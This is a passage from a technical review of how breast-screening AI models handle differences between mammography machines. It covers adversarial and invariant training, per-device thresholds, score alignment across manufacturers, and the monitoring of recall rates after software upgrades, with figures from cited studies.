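Here *hᵢ* is the patch's features, *h̄ᵢ* is its features after restyling, and each *hⱼ* comes from a patch in a benign image. The dot product measures similarity, and *τ* sets how sharply the penalty responds to it. The penalty is small when the patch resembles its restyled copy more than it resembles the benign patches. The developer averages the penalty over the malignant patches and adds the result to the ordinary error.

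Yang and colleagues trained MammoDG on scanned films from CBIS-DDSM, GE images from CMMD and part of TOMMY, a British collection from Hologic machines. They compared MammoDG with their own simpler baseline and with a version of Li and colleagues' method.

| AUC on | Baseline | Li and colleagues' method | MammoDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBIS-DDSM | 0.754 | 0.705 | 0.780 |
| CMMD | 0.802 | 0.807 | 0.818 |
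| TOMMY, part also used in training | 0.667 | 0.754 | 0.724 |
| The three above, pooled | 0.823 | 0.839 | 0.849 |
| TOMMY, other part | 0.699 | 0.692 | 0.729 |
| INbreast | 0.662 | 0.765 | 0.789 |

Of the last two rows, which Yang and colleagues count as unseen data, only INbreast, from a Siemens machine, tests a new manufacturer. The other part of TOMMY came from the same manufacturer and collection as some of the training images. Yang and colleagues also used the unseen data to choose the model, saving the version of the network that performed best on them. INbreast contributed 171 breasts, 46 of them malignant. With so few cases, an AUC near 0.79 has a margin of error of roughly 0.08 either way, so the lead over Li and colleagues' method may be due to chance.

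The contrastive penalty appears to explain little of the gain. In a smaller experiment without TOMMY, the baseline had an AUC of 0.605 on INbreast and the full MammoDG had 0.829. Most of the increase came from a module that evens out the features within each image and combines the two views of the breast. Replacing the contrastive part with an ordinary classifier lowered the AUC only to 0.822.

For every method in the table, the pooled AUC is higher than the AUC on any of the three datasets, which is the "AUC paradox" that Tsue and colleagues described. Ranking these test cases by dataset alone would give an AUC of about 0.76. MammoDG's scores therefore still differ between datasets in line with their malignancy rates. Some of this difference may be legitimate, since the cancers in CMMD could be easier to see, but the method did not make the scores independent of the source.

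### Adversarial training

Adversarial training targets the device signature directly. A second network receives the main network's features and tries to name the device. The main network's objective is to minimise

diagnosis error − *λ* × device error.

The minus sign rewards the main network when the second network makes mistakes. Training alternates between improving the second network's ability to identify the device and changing the main network's features to make that harder. A larger *λ* gives more weight to hiding the device. If the second network does no better than chance, and it is capable enough to have found any remaining difference, the features have the same distribution on every device.

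The device network needs no diagnoses, so a developer can use unlabelled images from a new machine, which are much easier to obtain than images with confirmed outcomes. In *Vendor-independent soft tissue lesion detection*, Van Vugt, Marchiori and colleagues (2018) tried this with Hologic as the labelled manufacturer and Siemens as the new one. Their collection had 5,009 examinations with 1,731 confirmed malignant lesions. An older program marked about 15 suspicious places per image, and a network then classified the patch around each. The table shows the percentage of Siemens lesions that the best of their three adversarial methods found at three rates of false alarms.

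| Training | 0.01 per image | 0.02 per image | 0.1 per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic only | 28 | 30 | 46 |
| Adversarial | 28 | 32 | 48 |
| Adversarial, balanced with guessed labels | 26 | 37 | 53 |
| Adversarial, balanced using examination labels | 32 | 38 | 56 |
| Fine-tuned on 44 labelled Siemens lesions | 32 | 40 | 57 |

Adversarial training alone hardly helped until the researchers also balanced lesions and harmless patches in the Siemens batches, using the current model's predictions in place of the missing labels. These predictions were slightly better when the researchers knew which examinations contained a cancer, even without knowing its location.

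The networks are now old, and the main lesson of the study is that fine-tuning on only 44 labelled Siemens lesions matched or beat every adversarial method. The adversarial methods were also unstable. Adam, a common training algorithm, made their results vary much more between runs, and two of the three methods failed to converge if one of the two competing networks became much better than the other.

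### Why identical features can discard disease

Balancing mattered because the adversary penalises any difference between devices, including a difference in cancer rates. Suppose 1,000 women attend on each of two devices, with 10 cancers on A and 300 on B. A perfect cancer model flags only those 310 women. A device network given only these flags can predict a flagged woman's device well, because 97% of the flagged women were on B. The adversary therefore penalises the cancer model even though it uses no information about the device.

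To avoid the penalty completely, the model has to flag the same number of women on both devices. If it flags 10 on each, it misses at least 290 cancers on B. If it flags 300 on each, it raises at least 290 false alarms on A. If it flags 100 on each, it raises at least 90 false alarms on A and misses at least 200 cancers on B. Whatever the number, it makes at least 290 mistakes, and that minimum depends only on the gap between the two cancer rates.

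The model could in principle still rank the women on each device perfectly, by giving the cancers the top 1% of scores on A and the top 30% on B while keeping the same overall distribution on both. But a score at the 80th percentile would then belong to a healthy woman on A and a woman with cancer on B, so the network would have to recognise the device to assign scores this way.

Statisticians call the condition that causes this trouble marginal invariance:

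*P*(features | device A) = *P*(features | device B).

Conditional invariance makes the comparison separately for each diagnosis:

*P*(features | diagnosis, device A) = *P*(features | diagnosis, device B).

The network must treat cancers on A the same way as cancers on B, and the same goes for healthy women. A perfect model meets this condition because it gives every cancer one score and every healthy woman another. So does an imperfect model with the same sensitivity and specificity on both devices. At 75% sensitivity and 94.6% specificity, it flags 61 of the 1,000 women on A and 263 of the 1,000 on B, because more of the women on B have cancer.

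A developer can train for conditional invariance by giving the device network the diagnosis along with the features. A woman with cancer was probably scanned on B, so the device network can partly predict the device from the diagnosis alone, and the main network is penalised only for features that reveal more than that. Alternatively, the developer can first sample the data so that both devices have the same cancer rate. A perfect score then has the same distribution on both devices, and an ordinary adversary no longer penalises it.

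Both options need confirmed diagnoses for each device in the training data, covering both women with cancer and healthy women. This removes the main advantage of adversarial training, that it can use unlabelled images from a new machine. Guessed labels can partly replace confirmed diagnoses, as in the Siemens experiment, but they can reinforce a model's errors. If the model misses many cancers on the new device, those cancers are labelled healthy, and training then makes the model treat them even more like healthy breasts.

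Conditional invariance also assumes that the cancers imaged on each device are similar. If device B is in a clinic for women with lumps, the tumours it images will tend to be larger than those on a screening device. The penalty then pushes the network to ignore size, which is useful information. Comparing only tumours of similar size would avoid this, but it would require more detailed records and leave fewer women in each comparison.

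### Device training in the Mirai risk model

Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2021), in *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk*, applied a conditional form of adversarial training to Mirai. Mirai predicts a woman's chance of developing breast cancer over the next five years, which is a somewhat different task from finding an existing tumour. They trained it on 210,819 examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital, almost all from two types of Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia and the newer Selenia Dimensions.

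To measure how much Mirai's output depended on the machine, the researchers trained a classifier to identify the machine from the predicted risks alone. When Mirai was trained without the adversarial method, the classifier had an AUC of 0.76, about what it would have if the average predicted risk differed by one standard deviation between machines. When Mirai was trained with it, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

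This is a good result, but on an easy case. Cancer followed 2.5% of the training examinations on the older machine and 2.4% of those on the newer one. With rates so close, marginal and conditional invariance are nearly the same requirement. Even a classifier given a perfect prediction of who would develop cancer could identify the machine with an AUC of only 0.502 on the test set, so removing information about the machine required giving up almost no information about cancer. The result doesn't show that the method would work as well with cancer rates of 1% and 30%.

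The machine was unknown for 220 examinations in the training set, 27 in the validation set and 36 in the test set, and all of them were followed by cancer. Something in the way the hospital's records were put together must have linked the missing entry to the outcome. If those images also looked different, a network could have used the difference to predict cancer, although these examinations make up only 4% of the training cancers.

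The developers first trained Mirai's image encoder without the adversary. They then froze the encoder and used the adversary only when training the later parts, because introducing it earlier had kept the training from converging.

Yala and colleagues say they did not test Mirai on machines outside its training data. Their results from other hospitals show that scores can shift even when the manufacturer stays the same. At a threshold chosen in Boston, Mirai flagged 14.8% of the women there who remained free of cancer, but only 6.9% of such women at the Karolinska hospital in Sweden, where the machines were also from Hologic. The Swedish women may have been at lower risk. For an earlier model from the same group, trained without an adversary, that share fell from 14.1% to 0.1%. Mirai differs from that model in several other ways, so the adversary may not be the reason its scores shifted less.

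Later studies have tested Mirai on other manufacturers' machines. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* tested it on Mexican women and used the C-index, which extends the AUC to predictions over several years. The C-index was 0.63 on Hologic machines and 0.55 on IMS machines, with intervals of 0.5–0.7 and 0.4–0.7, so the study was too small to show whether the difference was real.

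Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*. They ran Mirai and risk models from iCAD, ScreenPoint and Google on 112,621 British mammograms in which radiologists had found no cancer, 1,225 of them from women who later developed it. The images came from Philips machines around Cambridge and GE machines around Norwich. Three of the four models had nearly the same AUC on both manufacturers' images. The fourth had an AUC of 0.62 on Philips images and 0.68 on GE images.

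An agreement with the companies kept Rothwell and colleagues from revealing which model was which, so Mirai could be any of the four. Even if Mirai was one of the three consistent models, adversarial training would not be the obvious reason, because the other two were just as consistent. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, researchers would have to run versions of Mirai with and without it on the same images.

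### Invariant learning

Invariant learning is meant to find features that predict the diagnosis in the same way everywhere, whereas adversarial training is meant to make the features themselves look the same. For invariant learning, the developer divides the training data into environments, such as devices or hospitals, and adds a penalty when the model works differently between them.

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) chooses the model Φ that minimises

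Σₑ [ *R*ₑ(Φ) + *λ* × (slope of *R*ₑ(*w* × Φ) at *w* = 1)² ],

where *R*ₑ is the average error in environment *e*. The number *w* multiplies every score. If the error in some environment would fall when all the scores were stretched or shrunk a little, the slope there is not zero and the model pays a penalty. A model with no penalty has scores that are already on the best scale in every environment.

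Variance Risk Extrapolation (VREx) replaces the slope with the spread of the errors:

Σₑ *R*ₑ(Φ) + *λ* × variance of *R*ₑ(Φ) across environments.

It penalises a model that is much more accurate in one environment than in another.

Differences in cancer rates between devices cause problems for both IRM and VREx. Suppose a pattern is 20 times as common in cancers as in healthy women, on every device. Where 1% of women have cancer, a woman with the pattern has a 17% chance of cancer, and where 30% do, she has a 90% chance. No single score for the pattern is right at both rates, so IRM will usually penalise it even though it works identically on the two devices. For VREx, suppose the average error is 0.1 for a healthy woman and 1.0 for a woman with cancer, on every device. The overall error is then 0.11 at a cancer rate of 1% and 0.37 at 30%, and VREx penalises the gap. Equalising the cancer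 rates first would solve both problems.

Vo, Zare and colleagues (2025) tested the two methods on whole mammograms in *Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets*. They trained on five public datasets from the US, Portugal and Cyprus, treating each as one environment, and held out one dataset from Egypt and one from Sweden. In the table, "plain" training minimises only the average error. The second plain version uses the IRM program with its penalty set to zero.

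| Network | Training | CBIS-DDSM | EMBED | Egypt, held out | Sweden, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | Plain | 0.785 | 0.524 | 0.740 | 0.664 |
| ResNet34 | Plain, in the IRM program | 0.788 | 0.630 | 0.652 | 0.549 |
| ResNet34 | IRM | 0.460 | 0.391 | 0.436 | 0.495 |
| ResNet34 | VREx | 0.797 | 0.641 | 0.672 | 0.628 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | Plain | 0.797 | 0.746 | 0.832 | 0.727 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | Plain, in the IRM program | 0.759 | 0.705 | 0.798 | 0.669 |
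| ConvNeXt-tiny | IRM | 0.590 | 0.604 | 0.709 | 0.580 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | VREx | 0.775 | 0.748 | 0.785 | 0.596 |

Plain training had the highest AUC on both held-out datasets with both networks. Vo and colleagues conclude that developers are better off collecting varied data than relying on these penalties.

The experiment doesn't support the first half of that conclusion, because every model trained on the same five datasets. Showing that variety helps would require a comparison with models trained on fewer datasets. The ranking of the methods is also less clear than it looks. The two plain versions have the same objective, but their AUCs on held-out data differ by 0.034 to 0.115, so careful tuning mattered as much as the choice of method. The plain version in the IRM program is probably the fairer baseline for VREx, which did better than it on both held-out datasets with one network and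 worse on both with the other.

IRM's results seem to reflect failed training rather than a fair test of the idea. Its AUC on EMBED was 0.391, which is worse than guessing, even though EMBED was part of the training data. Vo and colleagues suspect that the penalty made training unstable and kept the model from fitting the data. The five datasets also selected patients in different ways, so their cancer rates very probably differed, and the penalties may have penalized the models for this difference. Dividing the data by dataset also does not test invariance to the device, because EMBED alone contains images from several machines.

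### When every cancer comes from one device

Suppose a developer has mammograms of 500 women with cancer, all taken on device B, and of 500 healthy women, all taken on device A. One model detects tumours, and another detects device B. Both classify every training image correctly and will do equally well on any test set built the same way. Because the two models give the same answer for every woman in the data, the developer cannot choose between them using any calculation based on the data alone.

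The methods above all fail for this reason. Balanced sampling cannot draw healthy women from device B, because there are none. An adversary that removes information about the device also removes information about the diagnosis, because the two are the same variable. Conditional invariance compares cancers across devices, but only one device has images of cancer. A model that detects device B can make almost no errors in either environment, so it also satisfies IRM and VREx, which penalize differences between environments.

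If B also supplied some healthy women, a developer can train on B alone, where the device no longer predicts the diagnosis. Adding healthy women from A without care brings the shortcut back, because every image from A shows a healthy woman. The data still include no cancers imaged on A, so any claim about the model's sensitivity on A rests on an assumption.

Outside information can supply the missing comparison between cancer and healthy tissue on the same device. The best would be images of cancers from device A and of healthy women from device B. Tumour outlines also help, because the network can learn to distinguish tumour patches from normal patches in the same image, where the device is identical. Van Vugt and colleagues trained on such patches, and Vo and colleagues began their training with them. A network trained this way can still learn the device signature when training moves on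 to whole images with one diagnosis per device. Images of the same phantom taken on both devices would also help to show how the devices' images differ.

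## Correcting scores after training: thresholds, alignment and monitoring

A screening programme or AI developer can correct for differences between devices without retraining the AI, by setting a separate threshold for each device or converting one device's scores to another's scale. Either correction can stop working when the machine next changes, as happened in north-east Scotland.

### One AI on five identical machines

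Researchers in Aberdeen ran Kheiron's Mia 2.0.1 on 55,916 screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019. All the images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines with no known differences between them. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several machines, including the older Lorad Selenia, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95 for cancers found at screening. It gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and Kheiron had preset the threshold at 0.1117. At that threshold, Mia had a sensitivity of 97.3% but a specificity of only 52.7%. It would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%.

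The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 examinations to set a new threshold. These came from 200 women with confirmed cancer, 4,000 with a clear screen three years later and 8,000 not yet confirmed healthy. Kheiron first set the threshold at 0.2938. The researchers plotted the resulting recall rate over time and found that it jumped suddenly on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. According to the file headers, each jump coincided with a software upgrade on that machine. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, kept the old software throughout, and Mia itself did not change.

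| | Old machine software | New machine software |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 45,660 | 10,256 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Mia's monthly recall rate at 0.2938 | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

This is unusually good evidence that the machine caused the change. A change in the season or in the women invited would probably have affected all five machines at about the same time. Cancer was also less common after the upgrade, so a rise in cancer cannot explain the extra flags.

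It is less clear how the upgrade changed the images. The Scottish researchers describe a change from version 1.7 to 1.8, but Mackenzie and colleagues identify the upgrade as version 1.10.0.412, whose release notes list the higher dose for thinner breasts and the optional change at the skin edge. If the Scottish version numbers are correct, those notes describe a different upgrade and the cause remains unknown.

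Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. The upgraded machines had imaged so few cancers that the researchers supplied 35 more, all from one machine. The table shows the results on 45,444 examinations that Kheiron had not used to set the thresholds.

| | Mia, preset threshold | Mia, threshold for each version | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
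| Recall rate | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Cancers flagged, of 303 | 298 | 277 | 261 |
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |

With the new thresholds, Mia raised about 16,000 fewer flags and missed 21 more cancers. It still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader, though Kheiron recommends using it alongside human readers, who could dismiss some of the flags. It also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers. Its recall rates still varied between machines, from 11.9% to 15.5%.

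The study covers one product at one centre. Two of the researchers worked for Kheiron, but academic staff carried out the evaluation on a system the company could not access.

### Setting a threshold for each device

Setting a threshold to reach a chosen flag rate is simple and requires no diagnoses. The programme sorts recent examinations from the device by score and places the threshold so that the chosen share lies at or above it. Setting a threshold to reach a chosen sensitivity requires confirmed cancers, which take much longer to collect. A flag rate of 5% estimated from 1,000 examinations has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, while a sensitivity of 90% estimated from 35 cancers has a standard error of 5 points.

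Kelly and colleagues used the quicker approach when Google's system flagged too many women at two London services. After about two weeks, they chose new thresholds, aiming to keep the AI's recall rate within 2 percentage points of the first reader's and the number of examinations sent to a panel below 2.5 times the usual figure.

| | AI before | First reader before | AI after | First reader after |
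|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The new threshold met the recall target at the first service but not at the second, where the AI's recall rate was still 5.3 points higher than the first reader's. The researchers had 2,320 examinations from the second service when they chose its threshold, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The two weeks of images may not have represented the following month, since recall rates varied considerably from week to week and cancer was more common in the second period.

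A threshold set for one device can fail badly on another. In Sweden, using a threshold from a different device increased false positives more than fivefold for two of three products. Even the right threshold cannot correct a model that ranks cancers poorly against healthy cases, which may explain why sensitivity stayed low on the Swiss Philips device after researchers tuned its threshold.

A large programme would also need many thresholds, given the variety of software versions and processing settings in the UK audit. The Scottish researchers expect many centres to struggle to collect enough data or to lack the expertise to set thresholds themselves. They suggest a national framework with representative data instead.

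### Aligning the whole range of scores

A threshold corrects the decision at a single point on the scale. Score alignment converts every score from a new device to the scale of a reference device, using the formula

new score = *F*ref⁻¹(*F*dev(*s*)).

*F*dev(*s*) is the share of examinations on the new device that score *s* or lower. *F*ref⁻¹ gives the score that has the same share of examinations at or below it on the reference device, so a score at the 90th percentile on the new device becomes the 90th-percentile score on the reference device. The figures below are invented.

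| Percentile | Score on reference device | Score on new device |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 8 | 14 |
| 80th | 20 | 32 |
| 90th | 30 | 46 |
| 95th | 45 | 62 |
| 99th | 80 | 90 |

A woman who scores 46 on the new device is at the 90th percentile, so her aligned score is 30. A score of 54 is halfway between 46 and 62, so it becomes 37.5, halfway between 30 and 45. If the threshold is 45, the AI flags 5% of women on the reference device and about 11% on the new one. After alignment, it flags 5% on both.

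Raising the new device's threshold from 45 to 62 would flag exactly the same women. Alignment also corrects the rest of the scale, which matters if radiologists see the scores, or if a programme uses one threshold to skip a second reading and another to recall a woman.

Alignment cannot improve the ranking within a device because the conversion never reverses the order of two scores. The woman who scored 54 still ranks above the woman who scored 46 after their scores are converted to 37.5 and 30. The within-device AUC therefore stays the same.

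Alignment can change the pooled AUC because it moves the scores of women imaged on one device relative to those of women imaged on another. In the earlier example of devices A and B, which had equal cancer rates and within-device AUCs of 0.80, alignment would raise the pooled AUC from 0.77 to 0.80.

The method assumes that both devices image a similar mix of women. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 women imaged on the reference device have cancer, but the new device is in an assessment clinic, where 100 of 1,000 have it. If the threshold flags 5% of women on the reference device, alignment makes the AI flag 50 women on the new one. Even if the AI scored every woman with cancer higher than every woman without it, it would miss 50 of the 100 cancers.

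Differences in cancer rates between ordinary screening sites do much less harm. For an AI with 75% sensitivity and 94.6% specificity, raising the rate from 5 to 10 cancers per 1,000 adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the share flagged. Differences among healthy women matter more, because they supply about 99% of the scores. If the new device serves women whose healthy breasts tend to score higher, for instance because of their age, alignment will remove that difference as if the machine had caused it.

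### A test on three unfamiliar manufacturers

Roschewitz and colleagues tested this kind of alignment in breast screening under the name unsupervised prediction alignment ("unsupervised" because it needs no diagnoses). They trained an ordinary network on 12,285 examinations from OPTIMAM and used 3,221 examinations from UK Hologic machines as the reference. They set the threshold where sensitivity and specificity were equal on the reference images, then tested the network on machines from three other manufacturers.

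They fitted each alignment on 1,000 examinations, tested it on 2,500 others, and repeated this with 500 random samples. The table gives the Youden index, calculated for individual images rather than whole examinations.

| Machine | Country | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

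The gain on IMS Giotto is large. If sensitivity and specificity are equal after alignment, an index of 0.651 means that both are about 83%. On Siemens and GE, alignment largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity but did not increase their sum, so the AI's trade-off was about as good before as after. Restoring the balance is still useful, because a programme chooses it for a reason.

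Alignment also brought the predicted probabilities of cancer closer to the observed share of cancers. Roschewitz and colleagues measured the average gap between the two, called the expected calibration error. On images from a new scanner, alignment reduced this error from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 measured on the reference images.

About 250 examinations from the new device were enough to restore the balance, and results were close to their best with 500 from the new device and 1,000 from the reference device. Many screening sites could collect 500 within days. The method worked in this test partly because the AUC stayed stable across all four manufacturers' machines and the share of images showing cancer was similar, at 1.8% to 2.5%. Roschewitz and colleagues expect alignment to work less well where the AUC falls.

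They also simulated clinics that replaced a scanner, added one or received a software update. Each week, they fitted a separate alignment for each scanner using its examinations from the previous two weeks. This kept sensitivity and specificity close together as scanners changed gradually. After a sudden update, however, the first week's alignment would use only images from before the update, and the second week's would use images from before and after it. A clinic could shorten this delay by starting a new collection on the day of the update.

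The simulated update only sharpened existing Hologic images, so it may not resemble a real update. The study also had close links to Kheiron, where several of the researchers worked.

Repeated automatic alignment can hide changes that a programme needs to notice. If scores rise because more women have cancer, alignment pushes the flag rate back down and leaves some of the extra cancers unflagged. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that a person can look for other causes. Programmes would also need to keep the original scores, because alignment is designed to produce the same distribution every time.

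### Breast density percentiles by manufacturer

The same idea applies to automatic measurements of breast density. Some programmes are considering extra scans for women with very dense breasts, because dense tissue raises the risk of cancer and can hide tumours. If the measurement differs between machines, a woman's chance of being offered an MRI scan may depend on where she went for screening.

*A practical work around for breast density distribution discrepancies between mammographic images* (Wagner, Cockmartin and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,083 women screened on Siemens machines, 531 on GE and 244 on Hologic. All attended the Flemish programme in 2017, at three centres within 50 kilometres of each other. Volpara's software estimated the percentage of dense tissue in each woman's breasts. The table shows the density at four percentiles.

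| Percentile | Siemens | GE | Hologic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 3.4% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 50th | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 80th | 12.3% | 10.6% | 9.2% |
| 90th | 16.1% | 13.6% | 13.8% |

To select the tenth of women with the densest breasts, a programme would need a density cut-off of 16.1% on Siemens, 13.6% on GE and 13.8% on Hologic. Applying the GE cut-off to the Siemens women would select roughly 16% of them instead of 10%. A linear conversion between manufacturers worked for low densities but not for the high ones, which matter most for this selection. Matching percentiles avoids assuming a linear relationship.

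The software analysed raw images, so the manufacturers' processing for display cannot explain the difference. Wagner and colleagues also doubt that the detector and X-ray beam fully explain it, because these are similar on the Siemens and Hologic machines. Only 244 women were imaged on Hologic machines, so only about 24 are above the 90th percentile, and the 95% interval for that cut-off is wide, from 11.1% to 17.1%.

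Percentile matching assumes that the women at the three centres had similar breasts. That assumption is plausible in Flanders, where the centres were close together and average ages ranged from 58.8 to 60.7. It is less safe in the UK data of Hickman and colleagues, where the Siemens group also had the highest Volpara densities but was older and had thinner compressed breasts. Matching percentiles there could remove a real difference between women along with any error from the machine.

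A programme cannot reuse the Belgian cut-offs with other density software either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* describes a Norwegian study in which Transpara 2.1 measured density in 200,000 examinations, half from Siemens machines and half from Hologic. It placed 3.3% of the Siemens examinations and 6.7% of the Hologic ones in the densest group, the reverse of the Belgian pattern. The two studies used different software and screened different women at different centres, and the Norwegian women screened on Hologic machines were more likely to live in cities.

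### Telling a new machine from a new mix of women

Alignment is safe only if the mix of women has stayed similar, so a programme first needs to know why the scores have moved. One possible measure is how much alignment changes each score on average, which is zero when nothing has shifted. This measure cannot identify the cause, because a new scanner can produce the same kind of difference as a change in prevalence. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) nevertheless describes it as detecting only changes in prevalence.

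*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* proposes a way to distinguish changes in prevalence from changes in the images. The method compares new examinations with a reference set, using both the AI's outputs and features from a second network that learned general image patterns without labels. If either comparison shows a shift, the method estimates the new prevalence from the outputs and resamples the reference set to match it. If the features no longer differ, the method attributes the shift to prevalence. If they still differ, the images have changed, and a further comparison of the outputs shows whether prevalence has changed too.

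The researchers tested the method on EMBED, varying the mix of six scanners. With 250 new examinations, comparing only the outputs detected 25% of the scanner shifts, while comparing features detected at least 80% with every trained network they tried. The full method correctly identified the cause in more than 80% of scanner shifts. When both the scanners and the prevalence changed, it was right 79% of the time.

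The low figure for outputs is less worrying than it sounds, because if a new scanner changes the image features but not the scores, the AI still flags the same share of women. Such a shift needs investigation but is no reason to change the threshold.

The main weakness for cancer screening is that the AI in this test estimated breast density in four categories, so "prevalence" meant the share of women in each category. A sample of 250 screening examinations contains only about two cancers, far too few to estimate the cancer rate reliably. The method also cannot distinguish a change in the machine from a change in the women's age or other characteristics, because both alter the images. Checking a record of when each machine changed could often be an easier way to tell them apart.

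### Monitoring by machine and software version

File headers record the machine model, station name, date and software version, and usually the processing settings and dose level. Mackenzie and colleagues found that checking only the software version can miss a change. One Hologic header entry contained up to 145 values, and machines in the same group of software versions had up to five different combinations of them. Few people outside the manufacturer could interpret all the values, but a monitoring program only has to detect that the entry has changed.

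The log should also record the AI's version, because developers regularly update their products. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes these regular updates. An AI update is easier to test in advance than an update to the machine's software, because a programme can run the new AI on stored images with known outcomes, whereas new machine software has not yet produced any images. Upgrading one machine first and comparing its flag rate with the others' would limit the harm. This is especially worthwhile because, as Mackenzie and colleagues warn, some upgrades cannot be reversed.

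*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to use statistical process control, a manufacturing method of setting limits for normal variation and investigating anything outside them. For a flag rate *p* among *n* examinations, the standard error is √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*], or about 1 percentage point for a rate of 12% and 1,000 examinations. The table shows margins of two standard errors, assuming that screening finds cancer in 6 in 1,000 women and that the AI flags 90% of those cancers.

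| Examinations | Margin around a 12% flag rate | Expected cancers | Rough margin around 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±9 points | 0.3 | – |
| 250 | ±4 points | 1.5 | – |
| 1,000 | ±2 points | 6 | ±24 points |
| 12,000 | ±0.6 points | 72 | ±7 points |

A jump from 12% to 30%, similar to the one in Scotland, would probably show within the first 50 examinations and be unmistakable after 1,000. Smaller shifts are harder to separate from ordinary variation, because the mix of women screened also changes from week to week. Limits based on a machine's own past variation would therefore cause fewer false alarms than limits based on the formula alone.

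Six cancers are far too few to estimate sensitivity reliably. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, the AI would still miss no more than one of the six in 42% of such samples, which would look quite normal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, a programme would need about 70 cancers, or nearly 12,000 examinations. An average machine in the Scottish study would take about three years to perform that many examinations, and its software might change in the meantime.

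Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking sensitivity to within 5 points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The number of examinations looks too low. At their detection rate of 8.03 per 1,000, finding that many cancers would take about 19,000 to 25,000 examinations. Pooling data from machines with the same model, software and settings would speed up the check, provided that those machines do produce similar images.

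A steady flag rate does not prove that the AI is still working. If an upgrade made cancers harder to recognise without changing the scores of healthy women, the flag rate would barely fall. A programme might learn of the problem only when human readers found cancers the AI had not flagged, or when cancers appeared between screens.

### What screening rules cover

Existing equipment checks may not catch changes that affect an AI. All five Scottish machines met the NHS's quality standards for breast screening, yet the upgrade roughly tripled Mia's recall rate. As part of UK quality control, staff regularly image a test object and score the overall image quality. But Mackenzie and colleagues report that medical physics departments generally do little routine testing of image processing. The researchers want AI suppliers, machine manufacturers, screening units and medical physicists to share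 responsibility for managing such changes.

In the US, the Mammography Quality Standards Act requires continuing review of equipment, staff and image quality. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* mentions the act as a possible model for checking AI, but this is not a requirement to test the AI after every machine upgrade.

According to Kelly and colleagues, the NHS programme requires two human readers, so replacing one with AI would require new national guidelines and changes to the screening computer system. Two human readers would limit the harm from a badly set threshold, but they would have to deal with the extra flags. The UK programme considers a recall rate below 9% acceptable after double reading and a panel's decision, so Mia's 13.0% would have been too high without human readers to reduce it.

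Regulatory approval does not guarantee that a preset threshold will work locally either. Mia had a CE mark, which shows that a product meets the applicable European rules, when it flagged almost half of the Scottish women. Automatic alignment also complicates regulation because it changes how an approved product behaves. Roschewitz and colleagues say that developers would need to agree with regulators in advance on how the software may change and who will oversee it. They see alignment as a way to correct scores between audits, not a replacement for comparing the AI with human readers.
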